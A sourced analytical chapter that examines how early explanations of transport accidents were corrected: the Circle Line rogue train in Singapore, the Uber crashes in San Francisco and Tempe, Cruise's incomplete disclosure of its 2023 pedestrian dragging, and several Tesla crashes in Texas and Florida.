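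That first statement was careful, but The New Paper's *4-hour delay on Circle Line leaves commuters frustrated* dropped some of its caution, reporting that preliminary investigations had found interfering signals to be the cause. The statement had announced that the mobile networks would suspend service along parts of the line if the faults recurred, so commuters could easily guess what the authorities suspected, even though it did not accuse the networks.

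The mobile networks suspended service for two hours on 3 November and for all of 4 November, according to Yahoo Singapore's *Circle Line disruptions due to faulty signalling hardware on one 'rogue train'* (2016). A chart in Liu's *Data Sleuthing and the Mystery of the Rogue Train* (2017) shows that trains still lost contact on 4 November, which largely ruled out the networks as the cause. There was already some reason to doubt the theory, because the line had run for two months without similar faults while passengers presumably used their phones as usual.

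### What the log held

Early on Saturday 5 November, the Ministry of Communications called Liu Feng-Yuan, who led the data science division of GovTech, the government's technology agency. Three of his staff, Daniel Sim, Lee Shangqian and Clarence Ng, volunteered to work that day. Sim explained the analysis step by step, with the code, in *新加坡政府数据科学部门如何利用大数据协助诊断环线地铁故障*, a Chinese translation of the team's post on a government blog.

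SMRT gave the team a log of the emergency stops. For each one it listed:

- the date and time
- the location, either a station or the stretch between two stations
- the number of the train that had braked
- the direction in which that train was travelling

The spreadsheet also had columns for the event and for remarks, but the method the team used to group the incidents needed neither.

The team first charted the incidents by time of day, location and train, but none of the three simple charts revealed a cause. The incidents rose and fell with the rush hours, were spread around the line with slightly more in the west, and involved 60 different trains.

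In hindsight, a moving source of interference would produce these results. A train that runs back and forth all day visits every station, so no single place stands out. It meets more trains at rush hour, when more are running, and over several days it can meet nearly every other train in the fleet. The train responsible was missing from the chart of faults by train, which was a clue, but few people would notice one missing train when 60 others had faults.

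Earlier investigators apparently had the same difficulty. In *Data scientists caught Singapore's 'rogue train'. Here's what else they can do* (Tech in Asia, 2016), Sim said the first plot his team saw showed where the incidents had happened but not when.

### Plotting time against position

The team then tried a Marey chart, which railways use for timetables. Stations run along the horizontal axis and time runs down the vertical one, so a moving train appears as a diagonal line, and a train going back and forth appears as a zigzag. The team numbered the stations from 0 to 29 and plotted every emergency stop as a point, using half numbers such as 28.5 for stops between stations.

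The points still looked random. The team replaced them with triangles pointing in each train's direction of travel, which didn't help much either. But when they zoomed in on 6 to 10 a.m., they saw that the faults came in sequences. One train would lose contact, and soon afterwards the train behind it, going the same way, would too.

A source of interference moving in the opposite direction from the affected trains would cause this pattern. Suppose a faulty train leaves HarbourFront, at one end of the line, at 8.00 and passes a station every two and a half minutes. At 8.10, four stations out, it meets a train heading for HarbourFront, which loses contact and brakes. At 8.20, four stations farther on, it meets the next one, which does the same. The log would show two trains travelling towards HarbourFront and a fault moving away from the station at the speed of a train. The faulty train would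 not appear in the log, because it never lost contact.

In GovTech's *The Passion of Data-driven Policy*, Liu compared the faults to the waves behind a boat. His team had at first mistaken these effects for their cause.

To test the idea, the team wrote a program that compared every possible pair of incidents, more than 33,000 in all. It linked two incidents if they met three conditions:

1. Both trains were travelling in the same direction.
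2. The later fault was farther back along their route than the earlier one.
3. The time between the faults, in minutes, was less than four times the number of stations between them. (Trains on the line take two to four minutes from one station to the next.)

The program then joined linked pairs into groups, so if incident A was linked to B and B to C, all three were in the same group. Of the 259 incidents, 189 (73%) fell into a group.

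That figure justified looking further, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The third condition set a maximum time between faults but no minimum, so the program could link two faults a minute apart at opposite ends of the line, even though no single train could have caused both. With around 33 incidents a day in late August, some would have met the conditions by chance, and Sim did not estimate how many.

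The shape of the groups was more persuasive. A train takes a little over an hour to travel the Circle Line from end to end. When the team drew lines at that speed through the groups, the lines closely matched the path of one train going back and forth, whereas several faulty trains would have produced several overlapping zigzags.

### Identifying PV46 and testing it on the line

The team could not use the log to identify a train that was not in it. SMRT needed more time to extract detailed records of where each train had been, so the team went to the Kim Chuan depot that night and watched video of trains arriving at and leaving stations around the times of the incidents. By 3 a.m. the train they most suspected was Passenger Vehicle 46 (PV46), which had been in service since 2015.

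The LTA and SMRT ran PV46 on the line during off-peak hours that Sunday, 6 November. Nearby trains lost contact and braked. No such incidents had occurred earlier in the day, before PV46 went into service.

On Monday the team obtained PV46's past positions and compared them with the log. The train's movements explained more than 95% of the incidents from August to November, and Sim thought the rest were probably the occasional losses of contact that happen in normal running. The first figure had been lower, at 73%, partly because the original theory was too narrow. GovTech's *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* (2016) explained that the program had looked only for faults caused by a train on the opposite track, while PV46 could disrupt any nearby train, including those behind it on its own track.

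The Sunday test is better evidence than either percentage, because the investigators chose when PV46 would run and could see what followed. The faults ended once the train was out of service, but that would prove little on its own, since they had also stopped for two months in September and October. The LTA called the hardware failure "intermittent", which probably explains that gap.

Engineers from the LTA, the Defence Science and Technology Agency and the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz then examined the train. They found that its signalling hardware was sending erroneous signals as well as correct ones, according to the joint statement of 11 November quoted in the forum thread *How the Circle Line rogue train was caught with data* (2016). The erroneous signals kept nearby trains from communicating properly with the trackside equipment. The LTA claimed only a "strong likelihood" that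 PV46 was responsible for the stoppages of August and September.

Accounts differ on who traced the faults to PV46. The Straits Times reported that defence engineers did so after showing that radio signals could disrupt the trains, while GovTech's articles credit its data scientists. *Mystery of Circle Line's signalling woes solved* (Tan, 2016) reported that the transport minister, Khaw Boon Wan, thanked both groups. The disagreement doesn't affect the finding, which rests on the test and the examination of the hardware.

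### The right kind of cause in the wrong component

This is the mildest error of the cases so far. The LTA and SMRT were right that radio interference was stopping the trains, and they admitted they did not know where it came from. Their mistake was to look for the source outside their own fleet. An outside source would have been convenient for SMRT and Alstom, but there is no sign that this influenced the investigation. The authorities tested the theory fairly and dropped it within days.

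Because they had identified the right kind of cause, some of their early plans remained useful. In January 2017, Khaw (2017) said in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that the LTA was still considering shielding the trains' antennas against stray signals and adding a backup antenna. By then, the faulty component had been replaced and PV46 was back in service under close supervision. The LTA and Alstom were still trying to find out why the component had failed and whether others from the same batch would fail too.

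The mistake about the component still had consequences. A shield might have protected the other trains, but PV46 would have kept transmitting. Passengers lost mobile service for a day, and investigators spent time on the phone networks that they could have spent on the trains.

The correction was possible because SMRT had recorded when and where each train braked and which direction it was travelling, without having to decide why it braked. If staff had entered only a cause, the log would probably have held 259 entries reading "signal fault" or "interference", which would have been accurate but almost useless for finding PV46. This is a good reason for an incident database to keep such details separate from any judgment about cause.

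However, the log covered only trains that had braked, so the team needed video to find a train that had been running normally. The team was also lucky that the incidents came so close together. Sim wrote that if the incidents had been more isolated, the zigzag would have been harder to see and the team would have needed more time and data.

The LTA had to correct another account of a Circle Line fault after the February 2025 incident that halted 17 trains. Its statement of 13 February said that a signalling fault had led to a power trip. On 26 February, Chee told parliament that there had been a signalling fault but no power trip.

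## Uber and Cruise: companies that explained their own self-driving cars

A self-driving car records far more about an accident than a Circle Line train did, but the company testing the car usually holds the recording and decides who sees it. In San Francisco in 2016, Uber blamed a person for what its software had apparently done. After a fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the local police chief offered an explanation before investigators had examined the car's logs. In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), correctly explained how a crash in San Francisco began but left out what its car did next.

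All three cars had an automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is engaged. Uber's cars carried an operator, often called a safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The Cruise car had nobody at the wheel.

### Uber's red lights, San Francisco, 2016

On 14 December 2016, the day Uber launched its self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one running a red light. The car was on a busy street in front of the city's Museum of Modern Art (Issac and Wakabayashi, New York Times, 2017, *Uber lawsuit highlights the rush to conquer driverless cars*). Uber said the incident "was due to human error" and suspended the operator. It added that such errors were why it believed in "making the roads safer by building self-driving Ubers" (Worland, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*).

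Ten weeks later, the New York Times reported that the cars' mapping programs were to blame, citing internal Uber documents and two anonymous employees. The programs had missed at least six red lights (Morris, 2017, *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*).

"Human error" could have meant either that the operator was driving or that the software was driving and the operator failed to stop it. The San Francisco Examiner understood Uber to mean that a human was driving, while The Drive, a car website, reported that Uber had admitted internally that the car was in autonomous mode. Both articles are in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 8*. Uber's remark about making the roads safer fits only the first meaning, because an operator's failure to correct a self-driving car is a poor argument for using them. The operator may still have been at fault for not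 braking, but Uber's statement didn't mention that the operator needed to brake because of the software.

This evidence is weaker than in most of the earlier cases, because no independent investigator published the car's log and readers had to trust a newspaper's account of documents they could not see. But the documents came from Uber and contradicted what Uber had said in its own interest. The company also had a strong reason to defend its software that week, because it was operating the cars in defiance of California regulators, who wanted them off the road. It withdrew them a week later, when the state revoked their registrations.

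The difference mattered for safety. Suspending the operator was a reasonable response if the operator had made a mistake, but a fault in the mapping programs could recur in any car that used them, whoever the operator was.

### Tempe, 2018: the pedestrian and the dark video

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The next day the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. She thought Uber was probably not at fault. Two days later the police released video from the car's dashboard camera, in which Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before the impact.

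The video was genuine, but it made the road look much darker than it was. Streetlights lit Herzberg's path, and investigators who visited the site at the same time of night reported considerably greater visibility than the recording showed (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

On 22 March, the police tested how far away a driver could see a person with a bicycle. An officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle near the edge of the road while another drove the same car towards her at 5 mph. He could see her from 637 feet away. That is a best case, since he was driving slowly and knew whom to look for, but a car at 45 mph takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance.

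Moir was right that Herzberg's actions mattered, but wrong that nobody could have done much to prevent the crash. Herzberg crossed where there was no crosswalk, signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross, and a blood test found enough methamphetamine to impair her judgment. The NTSB listed her crossing as a contributing factor. It also noted that the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash.

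### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object and then predicted where the object would go. The NTSB reconstructed what it made of Herzberg from the car's logs:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
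| 4.2 | Vehicle | Would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
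| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software never detected this. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

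When the system finally detected the danger, its design delayed the response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false detections would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually.

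The system's earlier confusion probably mattered more than the delay, although the delay looks like the decisive fault. The car lost about 4 mph in the last 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, if it had begun braking at once, within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would have lost about 10 mph and still hit Herzberg at over 30 mph. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation was not independent, but its result fits the timeline.

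The San Francisco broadcaster KQED had already simplified this sequence after the NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018. It reported that the car had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact but didn't slow down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. The braking was disabled, but KQED's version suggests that the software predicted a collision for all six seconds, when for most of that time it predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path.

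The disabled equipment was Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and there was no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its equipment switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

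Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a standard Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking would take priority, so it evidently could have kept the Volvo equipment running before the crash.

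### How much the NTSB left with the operator

According to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), headlines at first focused on Uber, but within days attention shifted to the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The evidence against her was strong. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

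The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and avoid the collision. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It does not divide responsibility into percentages, but it treated Uber's failings as contributing factors, not as the main cause. Those failings were inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

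The NTSB's own evidence makes that order debatable. The agency wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and tend to become more complacent as the automation gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars. That person had noted unusual events and could also have watched the road.

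Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them on video, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But it rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber had no safety division and no one whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

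This resembles the argument over the Santiago de Compostela derailment, where a driver missed his braking point and nothing else slowed the train. Vasquez is harder to excuse than that driver, who was answering a work call, because she broke a clear rule for an entire trip and most of her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed a car that depended on her attention in the situation where its software failed, and it made little effort to check whether she was paying attention. The NTSB's choice of probable cause is defensible if the question is who could have prevented this crash at the last moment, but Uber's decisions better explain why a crash like it was likely to happen eventually.

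Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019, and a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a whole system.

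### Cruise, 2023: the second half of the crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her.

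In the first public account, San Francisco's fire department said rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle. It did not mention another car, and early news stories blamed Cruise. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video showing that a Nissan had hit her first, so its executives set out to correct the record. They were right about the initial collision, and the police later judged the Nissan's driver to be "most at fault".

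Cruise then also omitted part of what happened, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The company's first statement, posted at 12:53 a.m., described the crash but not the dragging, which the people who wrote it did not yet know about. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director, Matthew Wood, told colleagues in a chat that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed.

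At 6:45 a.m., Cruise's senior leaders considered correcting the public statement and decided not to. One employee wrote afterwards that they were leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff kept showing reporters a video that ended before the dragging and telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". CNBC and ABC News published versions of this claim.

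The car did stop briefly before it moved again. But anyone told that it "came to a complete stop" would assume it stayed there, and senior members of the press team already knew it had not.

### Who heard about the dragging, and when

Cruise treated officials differently from reporters. Staff planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions, which they called letting the video "speak for itself". The table is based mainly on Quinn Emanuel's findings. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) both issued permits to Cruise.

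| Audience | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A shortened video and the "complete stop" claim | *Forbes* reported it on 6 October, citing a local politician; Cruise acknowledged it publicly on 24 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees | The same day |
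| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing, with no spoken mention of the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon but first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November |
| DMV | A video whose contents are disputed, with no spoken mention of the dragging | The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency; Cruise sent the full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | No video; Cruise employees say the agency declined to watch it | In December the agency accused Cruise of having withheld the information |

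The written reports to NHTSA are harder to explain than the frozen video. Before the meeting with NHTSA on 3 October, a deputy general counsel at Cruise called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". That afternoon the company sent NHTSA a written crash report that left out the movement, although NHTSA asked on the form for details of what happened after the crash. The deputy general counsel was one of the people responsible for approving the report. The paralegal who wrote it said he had not known about the dragging. A week later he said in an update that there was nothing new.

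On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It said in its order that the video it had seen ended with the car's first stop, and that Cruise had failed to disclose a later manoeuvre that may have caused "further injury to a pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. The firm thought the dispute was irrelevant because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

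### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Some of the people briefing officials learned of the dragging only while watching the video with them, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video within three hours of their meeting, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the dragging from the agency.

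But the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. The report also included second-hand accounts of a Cruise employee saying, after the DMV meeting, that "we dodged a bullet" because the agency had not noticed the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on bad internet connections.

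The case against Cruise is simplest when it comes to reporters, because the company kept giving them a description after its own engineers had shown it to be wrong. Its head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but a right to say nothing would not justify repeating a wrong description.

### When leaving something out changes the cause

Cruise's account named the wrong cause only if the dragging was decisive, and that depends on what the account was meant to explain. The Nissan's driver caused the first collision. An explanation of why the woman was hurt so badly should also include the robotaxi's second movement, which would count as at least a contributing factor, although nobody has published an estimate of how much of the harm it did.

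The omission also hid the part of the crash that Cruise could fix, which was how its robotaxi behaved with a person underneath it. Because Cruise blamed the Nissan's driver, the police had someone to look for, but nobody had a reason to examine the robotaxi's behavior. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should ground its cars until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and the cars stayed on California's roads for three more weeks, until the DMV stopped them.

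Omissions like this are hard to catch because each sentence can be accurate. A reporter who checked Cruise's first statement against the 14-second video would have found that they matched. To expose the gap, the reporter would have had to ask what the car did between hitting the woman and coming to rest, and then request the video of that period.

Waiting for the logs would have prevented the mistake in Tempe, where Moir spoke before anyone outside Uber could have known what the software had done. It would not have been enough in the other two cases. Cruise's first statement was an honest mistake at 12:53 a.m., but it became misleading a few hours later, when the company learned more and left it unchanged. In Uber's red-light case, it is unclear whether the company already knew about the mapping fault when it blamed the operator, or found out later and kept quiet. The public learned about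 the fault from employees who went to a newspaper.

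## Tesla crashes in Texas that were first blamed on the car

The first accounts of two Tesla crashes in Texas blamed the car, but recorded data later showed that the accelerator had been pressed all or nearly all the way down. After the 2021 crash in the Houston suburb of Spring, police wrongly said that nobody had been driving. After the 2026 crash in Katy, another Houston suburb, the driver said the car had been on autopilot. Tesla was largely right when it defended its car after the Katy crash, whereas Uber and Cruise had left out facts that made their cars look worse.

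Unlike the Uber and Cruise cars, these Teslas had a driver assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a human driver is responsible for supervising it. Tesla has a basic version called Autopilot and a more capable one called Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving after experts and regulators complained that it was misleading, as Condon reported in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026).

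### Spring, 2021: an empty driver's seat

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, hit two trees and caught fire. Its 59-year-old owner and a 69-year-old passenger died. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Mark Herman, the local constable, said his investigators "feel very confident just with the positioning of the bodies" that nobody had been driving, according to the Associated Press's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021).

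Herman did not say that Autopilot was on, and the Associated Press reported that this was unclear. But if nobody was driving, most people would conclude that the car was driving itself. His reasoning also depended on the unstated assumption that both men were still in the seats they had been in before the crash.

The fire destroyed the car's main data storage, which was inside the touchscreen console. Investigators recovered the restraint control module, which controls the airbags, but it was also damaged. The NTSB took it to its laboratory because these modules can record speed, acceleration, seat belt use and airbag deployment.

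In May 2021, while the laboratory was still working on the module, the NTSB (2021) reported that the owner's home security camera had filmed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. The car then travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. For Herman to be right, the owner would have had to climb out of the driver's seat within that distance, while the car was accelerating.

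Investigators also tested which functions would work in a similar car at the crash site. Autopilot needs both Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, to be on at the same time. The cruise control would engage, but Autosteer would not. The road had no painted lane lines, according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*.

The test showed that Autopilot could not have been steering, but not that a person was, since the cruise control could still have been on with the driver's seat empty. In October the NTSB (2021) announced that, according to the event data recorder, both front seats had been occupied and the car had reached 67 mph in its last five seconds. An impact had bent the steering wheel, as one would expect if a driver had been thrown against it.

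The final report of February 2023 added evidence of what the driver did. According to *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023), his seat belt was fastened and the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity". He had pressed it as far as 98.8%, according to *Tesla Texas Crash in 2021 Caused by Model S Drunk Driver* (CarComplaints). Investigators ruled out the cruise control by comparing the car's recording with their road test. In a passage Electrek quotes, they wrote that the cruise control would not exceed about 30 mph on that road and accelerated more gently than the crashed car had.

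The driver's blood alcohol was 0.151 grams per deciliter, almost twice the legal limit in Texas. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as his excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

### Why the driver was in the back

The NTSB concluded that "the available evidence suggests" the owner had been driving and moved to the left rear seat after the crash. The autopsy is consistent with this. He died of blunt force injuries, burns and smoke inhalation, so he was still breathing after the fire started. He was presumably trying to get away from the fire, which began at the front of the battery.

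Herman's investigators therefore reported accurately where the bodies were but mistook an attempt to escape for evidence that the car had no driver. Their mistake is understandable, because the scene was their only evidence that night. Their certainty was less reasonable, especially before anyone had asked a neighbour or looked at the owner's camera.

For the final report, the investigators also used data that Tesla supplied, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Not at Fault in Fatal Crash, Safety Probe Finds*. Shepardson and Jin's *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use* quotes their finding of "no use of the Autopilot system at any time" during this man's ownership of the car. That finding probably depended on Tesla's records, because a recorder that stores a few seconds could hardly cover the whole period of ownership. The main conclusion would stand without those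 records, since the video, the steering wheel, the road test and the event data recorder all indicate that a person was driving.

### Katy, 2026: engaged and overridden

Michael Butler was delivering food on 19 June 2026 when his Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit, and into a brick house. The car killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. That night the constable's office said the driver had claimed the car was on autopilot. The next day, according to ABC News' *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed* (2026), the Harris County Sheriff's Office said that Butler had been operating the car "with an automated driving assistance system". The quoted words did not attribute this claim to Butler.

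The claim was easy to believe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* reported that NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, had opened 46 special investigations over the previous decade into crashes of Teslas using driver assistance or self-driving features. The agency was also examining 58 incidents in which Teslas had reportedly broken traffic laws while using such features.

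Tesla replied on social media on Monday 22 June, three days after the crash. Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote that the story made no sense because FSD "drives slowly through neighborhood streets". Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, added that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. He said the car had reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

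Musk's argument was weak because he described how the software normally behaves, when the question was whether it had behaved normally. Elluswamy gave figures that others could check, although he published no data to support them. Tesla is now a party to the NTSB's investigation, and the agency's rules would bar it from making either statement.

The crash data supported Elluswamy's main figures. Investigators in Harris County found from the data that the car had accelerated to 73 mph in six seconds with the accelerator pedal all the way down, according to court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). They found no mechanical problems. Reuters reported in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) that the driver had not touched the brake in the minute before the crash. On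 15 July the NTSB, also using data recovered from the car, reported that the pedal was all the way down and the speed was more than 70 mph.

The system's state is easy to misreport because it isn't always simply on or off. The NTSB found that Butler had engaged FSD and then overridden it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Sued After Woman Killed by Car Crashing into Her House* (2026) reported Elluswamy as saying that the system "wasn't engaged", but he did not write that. After the NTSB's preliminary report, the headline on Condon's article stated that the car "was actually being steered by a human", but the NTSB had described only the pedal and had not said who or what was steering.

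### What the pedal reading leaves open

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the Katy crash. Its usual target of 12 to 24 months would put the finding between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The pedal reading explains why the car sped up, but not why Butler pressed the pedal. There are at least three possibilities:

- **He lost consciousness.** Butler told investigators that he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. But a person can faint without any of these.
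- **He wanted the car to go faster.** Investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Impatience could explain why he pressed the accelerator, but not why he kept it down while heading for a house.
- **He mistook the accelerator for the brake.** Drivers who make this mistake may press harder when the car doesn't slow down. This would fit a pedal that was still down after the impact, though none of the investigators has publicly suggested it.

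The reason matters to the criminal case. Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, and a judge set bail at $150,000. Manslaughter in Texas means causing a death recklessly. A driver who faints at the wheel without warning is not reckless, but one who floors the accelerator out of impatience may well be.

Avila's daughter and son-in-law filed a $1 million wrongful death suit on 23 June accusing Tesla and Butler of negligence, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). They argue that the car should have detected the end of the road and stopped, and they accuse Tesla of deceptive marketing. The override weakens their case but doesn't defeat it. Drivers need to be able to overrule the software with the pedal, for example to get out of the way of a truck, but a car could still limit how hard it accelerates towards a wall.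 The NTSB could name the lack of such a limit as a contributing factor even if it decides that Butler's action was the main cause.

### Key Largo, 2019: a driver who blamed himself

A crash in Florida is a reason for caution when Tesla blames the driver, even though the Texas crashes might suggest that its version can always be trusted in such cases. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

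McGee accepted responsibility for the crash, and had done so "from day one", according to a later Tesla statement quoted in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. In the lawsuit, Tesla also argued that his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In 2026, the company made a similar argument about the Katy crash.

The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla had said it did not have this material, but a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. That may be true, but without the expert, the jury would have had to decide the case without the recording.

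In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla says it should owe only $172 million even if the verdict stands, because a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation. The plaintiffs say the limit was a multiple of all the compensation, not just Tesla's share, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

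Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, two outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that punitive damages had no legal basis when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce objected to making carmakers liable for not adopting "non-standard automotive features" (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The appeal was still pending that summer.

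A jury's percentage is a judgment about legal fault and is weaker evidence of cause than an NTSB finding. This verdict could also change on appeal. Still, the case shows why a driver's confession is not enough to establish the cause of a crash. McGee knew that he had looked away from the road, but he could not have known what the car's software had detected or whether it should have warned him. His account was persuasive because it was true and against his own interest, yet the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla.

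### Who gets to read the data

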